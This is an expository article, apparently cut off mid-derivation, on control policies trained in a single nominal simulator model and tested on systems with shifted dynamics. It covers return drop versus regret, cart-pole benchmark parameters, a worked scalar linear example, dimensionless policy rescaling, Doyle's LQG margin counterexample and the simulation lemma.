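# Training a control policy on one nominal model and testing it on shifted dynamics

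## Nominal models, shifted tests and two ways to measure the gap

A control policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps a controller's observations of a machine to actions. Engineers commonly train policies in simulation because trial and error on a physical robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. To set up the simulator, they choose values for parameters such as the mass of each part, the friction of each surface, the delay between a command and its effect, and the strength of each motor. In the simplest case, they set each value once and keep it fixed. The simulator with these fixed values is called the nominal model, and the values are called nominal values. The machine the policy later controls will differ from the nominal model in some way, so a policy that performs very well in simulation may perform poorly on the machine or fail outright.

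Balancing a pole on a cart is the standard small example. In the version from the Gymnasium library of test problems, described on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, a hinge joins the pole to a cart on a frictionless track. At each step the policy observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It earns one point per step. The episode ends when the pole tilts past 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. OCaml's *package fehu*, a reimplementation with constants that match Gymnasium's, lists gravity as 9.8, the cart's mass as 1.0, the pole's mass as 0.1 and half-length as 0.5, and the push as 10. The policy observes none of these constants, so anything it learns about the pole's mass during training becomes a fixed part of its behaviour.

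### From one model to a parameter sweep

Write θ for the list of physical parameters and π for the policy. The return is the total reward that the policy collects in an episode, and its expected value is

J(π, θ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ],

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the length of the episode, and the expectation runs over random starting positions and any other chance in the system or the policy. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, define the same quantity with a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. (They also use the letter θ for the policy's own parameters and ξ for the machine's, which is a trap for anyone reading the two notations side by side.)

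The usual procedure then has three steps:

1. Fix the parameters at nominal values θ₀.
2. Train a policy π₀ that makes J(π, θ₀) as large as the training algorithm can manage.
3. Freeze π₀ and run it on systems with other parameters θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and so on, recording J(π₀, θ) each time.

Step 3 is a parameter sweep. A test system has shifted dynamics if its θ differs from θ₀. For the cart, a sweep might raise the pole's mass from 0.05 to 0.5 while keeping everything else at its nominal value. The policy is frozen because, if it kept learning during the test, the curve would mix its tolerance of the new pole with how quickly it adapts.

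Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a coarser form of this test on six simulated tasks. They trained policies with the default parameters, then tested them on parameters drawn at random from a box around the defaults and on more extreme values outside it. For the cart-pole, the box covered pushes from 5 to 15, pole lengths from 0.25 to 0.75 and pole masses from 0.05 to 0.5. The default-trained policies usually lost a good deal of performance inside the box and more beyond it. On a simulated one-legged hopper, PPO, a common learning algorithm, reached its goal in 86% of episodes at the defaults and scored about 10% on a composite of three tests outside the training conditions, two of which used the default-trained policy. However, Packer and colleagues picked the ranges by hand so that a default-trained policy would struggle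 in the box and fail outside it. The study therefore shows that such failures are easy to produce, but not how often ordinary manufacturing variation would produce them.

### Return drop and regret

The obvious measure of damage is the return drop, the return on the nominal model minus the return of the same policy on the shifted system:

drop(θ) = J(π₀, θ₀) − J(π₀, θ).

It is cheap, since it needs one policy and two evaluations. But it compares scores on two different machines, and the second machine may simply be harder to control. Regret keeps to one machine. Let J\*(θ) be the best return that any policy could achieve on the system with parameters θ. Then

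regret(θ) = J\*(θ) − J(π₀, θ).

Subtracting regret from the drop gives drop(θ) − regret(θ) = J(π₀, θ₀) − J\*(θ). If training found the best policy for the nominal model, the right-hand side is J\*(θ₀) − J\*(θ), the amount by which the shift lowers the best achievable score. The drop is then the sum of regret, which comes from training on the wrong model, and a change in difficulty that would have affected any policy.

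The two measures can give very different results. In this example with made-up numbers, a walking robot has a nominal mass of 10 kg, and its policy scores 1,000 at that mass, the best score possible.

| Shifted system | Score of π₀ | Best possible score | Return drop | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier robot, 14 kg | 700 | 720 | 300 | 20 |
| Slippery floor | 700 | 980 | 300 | 280 |
| Lighter robot, 8 kg | 1,050 | 1,300 | −50 | 250 |

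The change in score alone is not enough to tell whether a policy is fragile or robust. The first two rows have the same drop, but on the heavier robot the old policy is almost as good as a policy can be, because carrying 14 kg takes energy and reduces speed under any policy. On the slippery floor, a different gait would recover nearly all of the lost score. On the lighter robot the score goes up, so a sweep of returns looks reassuring, even though the policy scores 250 points below what is achievable on that robot.

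Packer and colleagues encountered the first of these problems. A slightly heavier torso changes the energy a simulated robot uses and therefore its reward, while the task of walking a set distance stays the same. They therefore compared policies by how often the robot walked 20 metres instead of by reward. This removes the effect of energy use on reward from the comparison, but the difficulty can still change, because a robot may become so heavy that no policy could make it walk 20 metres.

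On the cart-pole, the drop in return and the regret are often equal. A policy that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps scores 500, the maximum, whatever the pole weighs. If some policy can still do that on the shifted cart, the best possible return is still 500, so a policy that scored 500 at θ₀ has a drop equal to its regret. The cap also hides differences in how well policies balance the pole, since one that lets it swing to 11 degrees and back scores the same as one that keeps it nearly still.

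Regret is hard to calculate because the value of J\*(θ) is unknown for most systems. Researchers usually estimate J\*(θ) by training a new policy on the shifted system, but that training can also fail. In *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained PPO on five versions of an obstacle course for a simulated quadcopter, after checking that all five were solvable. On two of them, training converged to policies that repeatedly crashed on the same obstacle. Regret estimated from those two policies would be far too small. Even on the nominal model, π₀ may not be the best policy. Packer and colleagues found that policies trained on varied parameters sometimes beat the default-trained ones on the default model. Estimated regret can therefore be negative, which is impossible for true regret.

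### A wrong value and a missing term

If the real pole has mass 0.2 and the simulator has 0.1, the simulator has a wrong parameter value, and a different setting of θ would match the real machine. If the real track has friction but the simulator's equations have no friction term, no combination of masses, lengths and forces will make the simulated cart coast to a halt as the real one does. This is a structural mismatch, a difference in the form of the equations. *System Identification and Robust Control* (Schuster, 2020) makes the same distinction in control engineering, between models with a known structure but uncertain parameters and models that lack part of the dynamics. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, a textbook summary, explains that designers leave dynamics out because they do not know about them or want to keep the model simple.

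A parameter sweep can test errors in parameter values but not effects missing from the simulator, and sometimes a missing effect is hard to notice. In MushroomRL, another research library, the cart-pole environment (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.cart_pole*) accepts and stores a friction coefficient, 0.01 by default, but never uses it in the equations of motion. A researcher who swept that coefficient would get a flat curve and might conclude that the policy tolerates any amount of friction.

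Whether an omission is a parameter error or a structural one depends partly on how the model is written. A common format for describing robots to simulators, quoted on ROS Answers, has optional fields for joint damping and joint friction that both default to zero. A sweep can expose missing friction in that format because the term is there to vary. The same omission is structural in the cart-pole model, which has no friction term. Either kind of omission can have serious effects. Muratore and colleagues note that simulations often underestimate friction, and that the resulting motor commands may be too weak to move the robot at all.

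### Where nominal values come from

Some nominal parameter values come from data sheets. Where the manufacturer supplies no figure, Muratore and colleagues describe the typical first resort as system identification, which estimates a model's parameters from measurements of the real system, usually by minimising the squared error between predicted and recorded motion. Early methods in robotics fitted the parameters by linear regression and sometimes returned physically implausible values. Frazzoli (2011), in *Robust Stability*, points out that experiments on an unstable system are very difficult. On a cart-pole, for example, the pole falls over before anyone has recorded much unless a working controller is already in place. The course text *Uncertainty (in) modelling* notes that parameters can also drift unnoticed after they are measured, and that individual products of the same kind can differ.

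Other nominal values are simulator defaults that nobody changed. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research, the source file *user_init.c* gives a body the density of water, 1,000 kg per cubic metre, and a sliding friction coefficient of 1 unless the user specifies otherwise. A solid aluminium link left at the default density would have well under half its real mass.

Some nominal models are deliberate simplifications, so θ₀ need not be a best guess about the machine. *Uncertainty (in) modelling* works through a system whose delay lies between 2 and 3 time units. It notes that there is no single correct way to choose the nominal values, though the midpoint of each range is the intuitive choice. For the delay, it instead uses zero, which is outside the range, because a model without delay is simple enough for basic design methods. As a result, any set of models built around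 this nominal one and wide enough to cover the real delay also includes unintended models.

Engineers can also use domain randomization, which trains the policy on models whose parameters the simulator draws at random from a chosen range, so that the policy maximises the average of J(π, θ) over that range. Training on a nominal model is the limiting case in which the range is a single point. Zero-shot transfer means running a policy trained in either way on a new system without further training. The new system may be another simulator setting, as in a parameter sweep, or the physical machine. Transfer to the physical machine can fail badly, as it did when a policy trained on a simplified model was run on a laboratory pendulum.

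### The default parameters of a benchmark

Even standard benchmarks for the same task can have different parameters, as the two cart-poles above show. Gymnasium's has a cart of mass 1, a pole of mass 0.1 and a push of 10. MushroomRL's has a cart of mass 8, a pole of mass 2 and a push of 50. The pole is therefore 20% of the moving mass in MushroomRL and 9% in Gymnasium, and MushroomRL's push per unit of mass is a little over half of Gymnasium's. Both list a length of 0.5, but MushroomRL documents it as the length of the pendulum, while in Gymnasium it is half the length of the pole. A policy trained on one and tested on the other would face shifted dynamics, although a paper could describe both as balancing a pole on a cart.

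Defaults can also be accidents. According to the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, three successive versions of a simulated two-legged walker had a friction coefficient of 1.9 on the left foot and 0.9 on the right. The fifth version sets both to 1.9, which makes the right foot slide less and need more force to move. The foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* states that the robot models in this family date from around 2012 and are unrealistic compared with real robots, though hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them.

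Jayawardana and colleagues call the general problem task underspecification. The name of a task, such as "balance the pole", fits a large family of models, but researchers train and test on one member of it. They found that earlier researchers had chosen that member in three ways: taking a more or less arbitrary one, a "generic" one with the family's typical features, or a "simplified" one with easier dynamics. The supplement to *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the parameters that familiar benchmarks leave unspecified: for the cart-pole, the mass of the cart, the mass and length of the pole, and gravity; for the pendulum, its mass and length; for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum, the masses and lengths of both links; for the lunar lander, gravity, the size of the landing area and the dimensions of the lander's legs; and for the video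 game Pong, the length of the paddle.

To test how much the choice of model matters, Jayawardana and colleagues built 576 cart-poles from every combination of four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three push strengths and three levels of gravity. Four learning algorithms all reached a perfect score on the default cart-pole. Across all 576 models, PPO solved 61% optimally and the next best algorithm 56%, while nearly 17% of the models were difficult for all four. These percentages depend on the grid, which includes gravity at about a hundredth of the Earth's and weights every combination equally. The experiment also trained a new policy on each model, so it measures how the choice of model affects a training algorithm and does not directly measure how a frozen policy performs when the dynamics shift. It does support the conclusion that a perfect score on the default model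 carries little information about the rest of the family.

Of their five pendulum versions, they label the one with mass 1 and length 1 as the simplified member. Packer and colleagues list those same values as the benchmark's defaults. The other four versions are all heavier and longer. If the set had included lighter and shorter pendulums, the default might have fallen somewhere in the middle. Its place in the family therefore depends on which other versions are included, not just on its own values.

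There are two questions to ask about any policy trained this way. The first is why it fails when the parameters move away from θ₀, even though the policy has not changed. The second is how training at a different θ₀ would have moved the set of systems on which it fails.

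## A one-dimensional linear system worked by hand

The simplest system in which a nominal-trained policy can fail has a single number x for its state and a single number u for its action:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t).

Roughly, x is the tilt of a nearly upright pole and u is the push that a motor gives it at each time step. The number a is the factor by which the tilt grows in one step if the motor does nothing, and b is how strongly a push affects the tilt. A motor twice as strong doubles b. The engineer knows that a is 1.5, so an uncorrected tilt grows by half at every step. Only b is uncertain. Its value is b₀ in the nominal model and b in the real system. The costs and limits for this system are calculated from the equation, not measured in an experiment.

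Control engineers usually count costs where reinforcement learning counts rewards, so a return is a cost with the sign reversed. Let the cost be the sum of x² over all time steps, with no charge for the action, however large it is. On the nominal model the best policy is then

u = −(a/b₀)·x,

which brings the state to zero in one step. Starting from x = 1, the cost is 1, all of it from the first step, before any action has had an effect. Policies of this sort are examples of certainty equivalence, which Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, define as designing a controller as though the estimated model were the truth.

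On the real system the same policy gives

x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) − b·(1.5/b₀)·x(t) = c·x(t), with c = 1.5·(1 − b/b₀).

Each step multiplies the state by c. The cost from x = 1 is 1 + c² + c⁴ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − c²) if c lies between −1 and 1 and grows without limit otherwise. For b₀ = 1 the numbers are:

| True b | Multiplier c | Cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
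| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | no limit (unstable) |
| 1.7 | −1.05 | no limit (unstable) |

As the motor gets weaker, the cost is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. A motor 20% weaker than the nominal one adds 10% to the cost, and a motor 60% weaker multiplies it by five. At b = 0.34 the cost is about 50, and at b = 1/3 it is infinite. The multiplier c grows in proportion to the error in b, and the extra cost is c²/(1 − c²). Squaring c keeps the extra cost tiny for small errors, but as c approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the cost grows without bound. A parameter sweep that stopped at b = 0.6 would give little indication of what happens at 0.3.

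Short tests can also miss the instability. With b = 1.7, the state grows to only 1.6 times its starting size after ten steps, but to about 130 times after a hundred.

Actions add nothing to the cost, so a policy tuned to the true b could bring the state to zero in one step on any of these systems. The best possible cost is therefore 1 on all of them, and the return drop equals the regret. All of the extra cost arises because the policy's gain, the factor by which it multiplies the state, suits a motor of a different strength.

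### Overestimating and underestimating the motor

Now let the true b be 1 and the engineer choose b₀. The policy is stable when b/b₀ lies between 1/3 and 5/3, so b₀ must lie between 0.6 and 3. The engineer can overestimate b by a factor of almost three but underestimate it by no more than 40%.

The effect of a factor-of-two error in b₀ depends on its direction. With b₀ = 2, the policy pushes half as hard as it should, the state shrinks by a quarter at each step, and the cost is 2.29. With b₀ = 0.5, it pushes twice as hard as it should. Each step then flips the state's sign and multiplies its magnitude by 1.5, which is the same growth rate as with no control.

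As b₀ rises above the true b, the pushes weaken towards zero, so the multiplier never exceeds 1.5. Underestimating b can make the multiplier arbitrarily large in magnitude. At b₀ = 0.1, for example, it is −13.5. An engineer with this cost function who is unsure about the motor should lean towards a high nominal value of b.

This asymmetry concerns the choice of b₀ for a given machine. For a given policy, the safe range of b is symmetric, extending two thirds of b₀ to either side of b₀. Both results come from the same inequality, but the gain has b₀ in its denominator, so raising and lowering b₀ by the same amount change the gain by different amounts.

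The upper limit on b also depends on time running in discrete steps. The policy holds each push for a whole step, so a push that is too strong carries the state past zero before the next correction. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) restates the classical continuous-time result for optimal linear controllers, in which the stable range runs from half the modelled strength to infinity. It also notes that the guarantees are generally weaker in discrete time.

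### One nominal value for a range of motors

Suppose the engineer knows only that b is between 0.5 and 1.9. The policy has to be stable at both ends of this range. At the strong end, 1.9/b₀ must be below 5/3, so b₀ must exceed 1.14. At the weak end, 0.5/b₀ must be above 1/3, so b₀ must be below 1.5.

| Nominal b₀ | Cost at b = 0.5 | Cost at b = 1 | Cost at b = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.29 | 1 | unstable |
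| 1.2 | 4.27 | 1.07 | 4.27 |
| 1.4 | 14.3 | 1.22 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 | unstable | 2.02 | 1 |

A policy trained at b₀ = 1 scores perfectly if the real value is 1 but fails on the strongest motors, and one trained at 1.9 fails on the weakest. Training at 1.2, the midpoint of the range from 0.5 to 1.9, gives the lowest worst-case cost because the policy does equally badly at both ends. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the range is instead the geometric mean, 0.97, and a policy trained there is unstable at b = 1.9.

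Domain randomization over the same range would choose the gain with the lowest average cost. Fujinami and colleagues note that this average is infinite if the controller fails to stabilize the system on any part of the range with nonzero probability, so minimizing it also forces stability almost everywhere in the range. If every b from 0.5 to 1.9 is equally likely, the best gain is about 1.2 and the average cost is about 1.50. Nominal training at b₀ = 1.25 gives the same gain. A single well-chosen nominal model can therefore produce the same policy as randomized training in this system, because the policy has only one parameter. A neural network has thousands, and there may be no single nominal model that leads training to the same parameter values as randomization.

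Neither method helps if the range is too wide. Take any policy of the form u = −k·x, with a fixed gain k from whatever source. Each step multiplies the state by a − bk, which lies between −1 and 1 only if bk lies between a − 1 and a + 1. The weakest motor requires k to be large enough and the strongest requires it to be small enough:

(a − 1)/b_min < k < (a + 1)/b_max.

Some k satisfies both conditions only if

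b_max/b_min < (a + 1)/(a − 1).

For a = 1.5 the right-hand side is 2.5/0.5 = 5. The range from 0.5 to 1.9 has a ratio of 3.8, so gains between 1 and 1.316 stabilise every model in it. If the strongest motor is five or more times as strong as the weakest, no fixed linear gain works. The limit falls as the uncontrolled system becomes more unstable, from 21 for a = 1.1 to 3 for a = 2 and 2 for a = 3. Work on larger linear systems often assumes that such a gain exists. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026), for example, makes this assumption and notes that it holds when the models differ little enough.

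Whether a cleverer controller can exceed the limit depends on how b behaves. Ranade and Sahai (2017), in *Control Capacity*, studied the case in which the system draws a new b at random from the range at every step. They allowed the controller any rule, including rules that use the whole history, and required the state to stay bounded with certainty. Under those conditions no rule beats a fixed linear gain, and their limit works out to the same ratio. (The fraction in their formula is upside down in the main theorem and correct in the lemma that supports it.)

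If b is unknown but constant, memory helps. *Tannenbaum's gain-margin optimization meets Polyak's heavy-ball algorithm* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the limit for linear controllers that also use past measurements. For a system with one unstable factor and a one-step delay, like this one, the limit is the square of the earlier ratio, or 25 for a = 1.5. A nonlinear controller can exceed this limit. Without noise, it needs one nonzero push to solve x(1) = 1.5·x(0) + b·u(0) for b, and it can use the exact gain from the second step. A frozen policy can do this too if it has memory. The policy u = −k·x has none, so it can't infer b from the effect of its last push.

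### When actions are expensive

Leaving actions unpenalized is one extreme. At the other, the penalty on pushes is so large that the tilt hardly matters, except that the policy must still bring it to zero eventually. The objective is then in effect the sum of u².

The optimal gain again follows by hand. On the nominal model a gain k multiplies the state by c₀ = 1.5 − b₀k at each step, so from x = 1 the pushes cost k²/(1 − c₀²) in total. Replacing k by (1.5 − c₀)/b₀ and setting the derivative with respect to c₀ to zero gives c₀ = 1/1.5, or 0.667. The gain is therefore (1.5 − 0.667)/b₀, and the policy is

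u = −(0.833/b₀)·x.

The controller removes only a third of the tilt at each step, because removing it faster would take more control effort. The growth factor 1.5 therefore becomes its reciprocal, 2/3, which fits a general pattern. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) explains that in discrete-time problems with quadratic costs, the characteristic factors of the optimality equations come in pairs λ and 1/λ, and only one combination of them gives a stable system. Belabbas and Chen (2025), in *On Infinite-horizon Minimum Energy Control*, describe the continuous-time counterpart, in which the stabilising controller that uses the least energy turns each unstable growth rate into decay at the same rate.

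On the true system the multiplier is now 1.5 − 0.833·b/b₀, and the two costs compare as follows:

| | Free actions | Very expensive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal gain for nominal b₀ | 1.5/b₀ | 0.833/b₀ |
| Stable values of b/b₀ | 0.333 to 1.667 | 0.6 to 3 |
| Safe b₀ if b = 1 | 0.6 to 3 | 0.333 to 1.667 |
| Safe b₀ if b may be 0.5 to 1.9 | 1.14 to 1.5 | 0.633 to 0.833 |
| Gains that these b₀ produce | 1 to 1.316 | 1 to 1.316 |

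The two safe ranges in the fourth row do not overlap. Training at the midpoint, 1.2, gives a policy that stabilises every motor in the range if actions carry no penalty, but with a very large penalty it gives one that lets the tilt grow by 15% per step on the weakest motor. The same gains stabilise the motors in both cases, but which nominal values produce those gains depends on the penalty. An engineer therefore cannot choose a safe nominal value from the parameter range alone.

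The penalty on actions also determines which error in estimating the motor's strength is more dangerous. With no penalty, the policy pushes as hard as is useful, so underestimating the motor's strength soon makes it overshoot. With a large penalty, the policy pushes just hard enough to reduce the tilt slowly, so overestimating the motor's strength soon leaves its push too weak to hold the pole.

Return drop and regret also differ, since a weak motor now makes the task harder for any policy. The lowest possible cost on a system with motor strength b is 1.25/b². A policy trained at b₀ = 1 achieves the optimum of 1.25 there. At b = 0.8 its cost rises to 2.27, but the lowest possible cost is 1.95, so only 0.32 of the 1.02 increase is regret. At b = 2 its cost falls to 0.71, but a policy designed for that motor would have a cost of 0.31.

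### Changes that amount to a change of units

In all these formulas, the stability of a nominal-trained policy depends on b and b₀ only through the ratio b/b₀. Measuring pushes in units half as large doubles every u and halves b without changing the machine. A motor of half the strength also halves b, and multiplying the policy's output by b₀/b corrects either change. For b₀ = 1 and b = 0.4, the action −1.5·x becomes −3.75·x, and the cost falls from 5.26 back to 1 without any retraining. A change in a can't be corrected by rescaling this way, because a is a ratio of two tilts and has no unit.

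*Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith, 2025) applies this idea to mass, length and gravity. A Markov decision process, the standard description of a control task in reinforcement learning, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the next state and a reward. The dimensionless version turns the states and actions into pure numbers by dividing each measured quantity by a suitable combination of mass, length and gravity. The method relies on Buckingham's Π theorem (1914), by which a physical relation among d quantities that involve k basic dimensions, such as mass, length and time, can be written with only d − k dimensionless quantities.

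A pendulum with a motor at its pivot shows which changes this covers. Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, writes its motion, with the angle θ measured from upright, as

m·l²·θ̈ − m·g·l·sin θ = τ,

where m is the mass, l the length, g gravity, τ the motor's torque and θ̈ the angular acceleration. Dividing by mgl, the torque that holds the pendulum horizontal, and counting time in units of √(l/g) gives

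θ″ − sin θ = τ/(mgl).

Mass and length no longer appear, so a heavier or longer pendulum is the same pendulum in other units, as long as the rest of the task scales too. Suppose the motor can deliver at most 5 N·m to a pendulum of 1 kg and 1 m. With g = 10, that limit is half of mgl. A 2 kg pendulum of the same length is equivalent only if its motor can deliver 10 N·m. With the 5 N·m motor, the limit is a quarter of mgl, and no change of units makes the two tasks the same. The weights in the cost must scale in the same way. Girard computed optimal policies for nine pendulum tasks, divided into three groups so that the tasks in each group had matching ratios. Within each group, the dimensionless policies agreed apart from small errors due to the computing grid.

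To reuse an existing policy π₀ from a pendulum with values m₀, l₀ and g₀, the rescaling takes three steps:

1. Multiply the observed angular speed by √(l·g₀/(g·l₀)). The angle stays as it is, since angles have no unit.
2. Give the angle and the rescaled speed to π₀.
3. Multiply the torque it returns by m·g·l/(m₀·g₀·l₀).

For a pendulum twice as long, with the same mass and gravity, the policy receives 1.41 times the measured speed, and the motor applies twice the torque the policy returns. Girard proved that the scaled policy is optimal on the new system if π₀ was optimal on the old one and all the dimensionless ratios match. The proof applies to any policy, including a black-box neural network, but it doesn't guarantee optimality if the ratios differ.

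Girard also found cases in which one ratio stops mattering. A torque limit far above anything the policy would use has no effect, and a limit tight enough to keep the motor at full power almost all the time makes the cost weight irrelevant. The scalar system behaves similarly. Multiplying the output by b₀/b is exact when the weight on u² is zero or very large, but with a moderate weight it is exact only if the weight also changes in proportion to b².

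### What the experiments found

Charvet and colleagues trained policies on one nominal pendulum, with a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, and one nominal cart-pole, with a pole of 0.1 kg and 1 m. They used a data-efficient algorithm that learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics and uses that model to improve the policy. For each task, they trained one policy in ordinary units and another in dimensionless ones. They then varied mass and length together and measured the share of 100 episodes that ended with the system at rest.

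On the pendulum, the ordinary policy already worked over a considerable range, which Charvet and colleagues attribute to the probabilistic training. The dimensionless one extended the range, for example to masses of up to 2.4 kg for lengths below 0.9 m. On the cart-pole the gain was much larger. But their success count needs some caution, because an episode counts as a success if the system comes to rest away from the target. The cart-pole result also lacks the exactness of the theory. Their list of physical parameters contains the pole's mass and length and gravity but not the cart's mass, and if the cart stays the same while the pole gets heavier, the ratio of the two masses changes. (The pendulum formulas that they print for torque and angular speed are not actually dimensionless; those above follow Girard.)

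In a follow-up, *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) rescaled existing policies expressed in ordinary units and compared each with its unchanged version. Their first test was a simulated pendulum whose mass, length and torque limit varied up to tenfold in either direction. The rescaled policy stayed optimal wherever the ratios matched, and elsewhere it outperformed the unchanged one over a wider range. Extra available torque harmed neither policy because it went unused. In the scalar system, by contrast, a stronger motor turns the same command into a larger push. Raising a motor's limit is much safer than raising its gain, although "motor strength" can mean either.

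Pascoa and colleagues also tried the method on a physical pendulum with a carbon-fibre arm. They trained a neural network in simulation at 1.07 kg, 0.37 m and a torque limit of 1.6 N·m. On the physical pendulum, they changed the mass with metal plates, slid the mass along the arm to change the length, and set the torque limit in software. Two other settings, one lighter and shorter and the other heavier and longer, had almost the same ratio of torque limit to mgl as the original, about 0.41. The rescaled policy again did better over more settings than the unchanged one. The third test, on a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, gave the same result for masses and leg lengths between half and twice the original.

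The HalfCheetah test is easier than it sounds, because when Pascoa and colleagues changed the runner's mass and leg length, they also changed its joint stiffness, damping, motor inertia and torque limits to keep the ratios equal. They left only the body length out of proportion. A payload on a real robot adds mass without changing the springs or motors. An ordinary parameter sweep also changes some parameters without adjusting the others to match, so the exact theory doesn't cover most of its test systems, and any benefit from rescaling there has to be tested by experiment.

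### Why the new parameters must be known

The rescaling formulas use the mass and length of the system the policy now runs on, so someone has to measure both. Charvet and colleagues call this the main weakness of their approach. In their experiments, they give the policy the true values, which stay constant during each episode. They suggest that a robot could estimate these values from exploratory movements but, like Pascoa and colleagues, leave an estimator to future work. The method also requires the dimensions of every measured quantity, which can be laborious to work out for a complicated robot.

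In the scalar system it is easy to see what an error in the measurement does. Suppose the engineer's estimate of b at test time is b̂. Multiplying the nominal policy's output by b₀/b̂ gives

u = (b₀/b̂)·(−1.5/b₀)·x = −(1.5/b̂)·x.

The nominal value b₀ cancels, leaving the estimate b̂ in its place. With no penalty on actions, the rescaled policy is stable if b̂ is between 0.6 and 3 times the true b. With a very large penalty, it is stable if b̂ is between 0.333 and 1.667 times the true b. The same limits applied to b₀ before, so an error in measuring b at test time affects stability as much as an equal error in b₀ during training.

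## What has been proved about designing on an estimated model

When actions carried no penalty, the scalar policy stayed stable for any motor between a third and five thirds of the nominal strength. But that policy had exact measurements of the tilt, whereas most real controllers work from noisy sensors that miss part of the state. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that the optimal controller has no guaranteed margins of error under those conditions.

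### Doyle's counterexample

In a linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem, the dynamics are linear, the cost is quadratic, and the disturbances and sensor errors are Gaussian noise. With full-state feedback, the controller measures every component of the state without error, and the optimal policy, called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), multiplies each component by a fixed gain. In LQG, the controller gets only noisy measurements of part of the state, so it has to estimate the full state. A Kalman filter does this by running a copy of the nominal model alongside the machine and correcting the copy after each measurement. The controller then applies the LQR gains to the estimate as if it were the true state. This combination is optimal if the machine matches the nominal model.

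In continuous time, an LQR controller with full-state feedback tolerates a motor with at least half the modelled strength, with no upper limit. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, adds that discrete-time controllers approach the same margins as the sampling rate rises, and that LQG controllers don't have this guarantee.

Doyle's example has two state variables, and Tu (2017) works it out in full:

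ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w

y = x₁ + v

The dots denote rates of change. The disturbance w has variance σ², and the sensor noise v has variance 1. The motor strength m is 1 in the nominal model. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how much the state matters relative to the action.

On the nominal model the optimal action is u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂), where x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the filter's estimates and f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects both estimates by d·(y − x̂₁), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ²). The machine and the filter together have four variables, and their growth rates are the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial. Only its last two coefficients depend on m:

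linear coefficient: d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f

constant coefficient: 1 + (1 − m)·d·f

All four motions can die out only if every coefficient is positive. The constant coefficient turns negative once m exceeds 1 + 1/(d·f), so when the gains are large, a motor only slightly stronger than the nominal one destabilises the system. A motor that is too weak also destabilises it. The table gives the exact limits, calculated from the polynomial, for equal values of q and σ².

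| q and σ² | Gains f and d | Excess motor strength tolerated | Shortfall tolerated | Shortfall tolerated with full-state feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 4 | 6.25% | 7.6% | 50% |
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% | 7.9% | 53% |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.67% | 6.2% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.0096% | 0.95% | 98% |

With full-state feedback there is no upper limit on motor strength, and the lower limit improves as q grows. With the filter, the tolerated error in either direction shrinks towards zero. In Tu's numerical case, with both gains at 10,000, a motor one part in a million too strong makes the system unstable. In this example, low penalties on control and high assumed noise make the design more sensitive to errors, although Doyle points out that engineers had often regarded them as ways to make a design less sensitive.

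The filter causes the problem because its copy of the model has m fixed at 1. When a stronger motor moves the machine further than the copy predicts, the filter treats the difference as a disturbance and corrects its estimates accordingly. In the scalar system, memory could help a controller infer the motor's strength. This controller also has memory, but uses it to estimate the state, assuming the motor's strength is known.

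The example is somewhat special because the same disturbance enters both equations. If the disturbance entered only the second equation, alongside the command, and the designer assumed it to be very strong, the margins would approach those of full-state feedback. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. The counterexample rules out a guarantee that covers every LQG controller, but it doesn't show that every one is fragile, so engineers have to check the margins of each design.

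### The simulation lemma

Another type of theorem starts from the size of the model error and bounds how much that error can change the value of any policy. The best known in reinforcement learning is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024) restate and improve it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

The lemma uses discounted returns, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the return from state s on the real system and V̂(s) the return on the model, and let P(s′|s) and P̂(s′|s) be the corresponding probabilities of moving from s to s′. Suppose the rewards are the same in both, and that from every state the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities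 add up to at most ε.

A return is the immediate reward plus γ times the average return from the next state. Subtracting the two versions of that equation gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·Σ P̂(s′|s)·[V(s′) − V̂(s′)] + γ·Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)]·V(s′).

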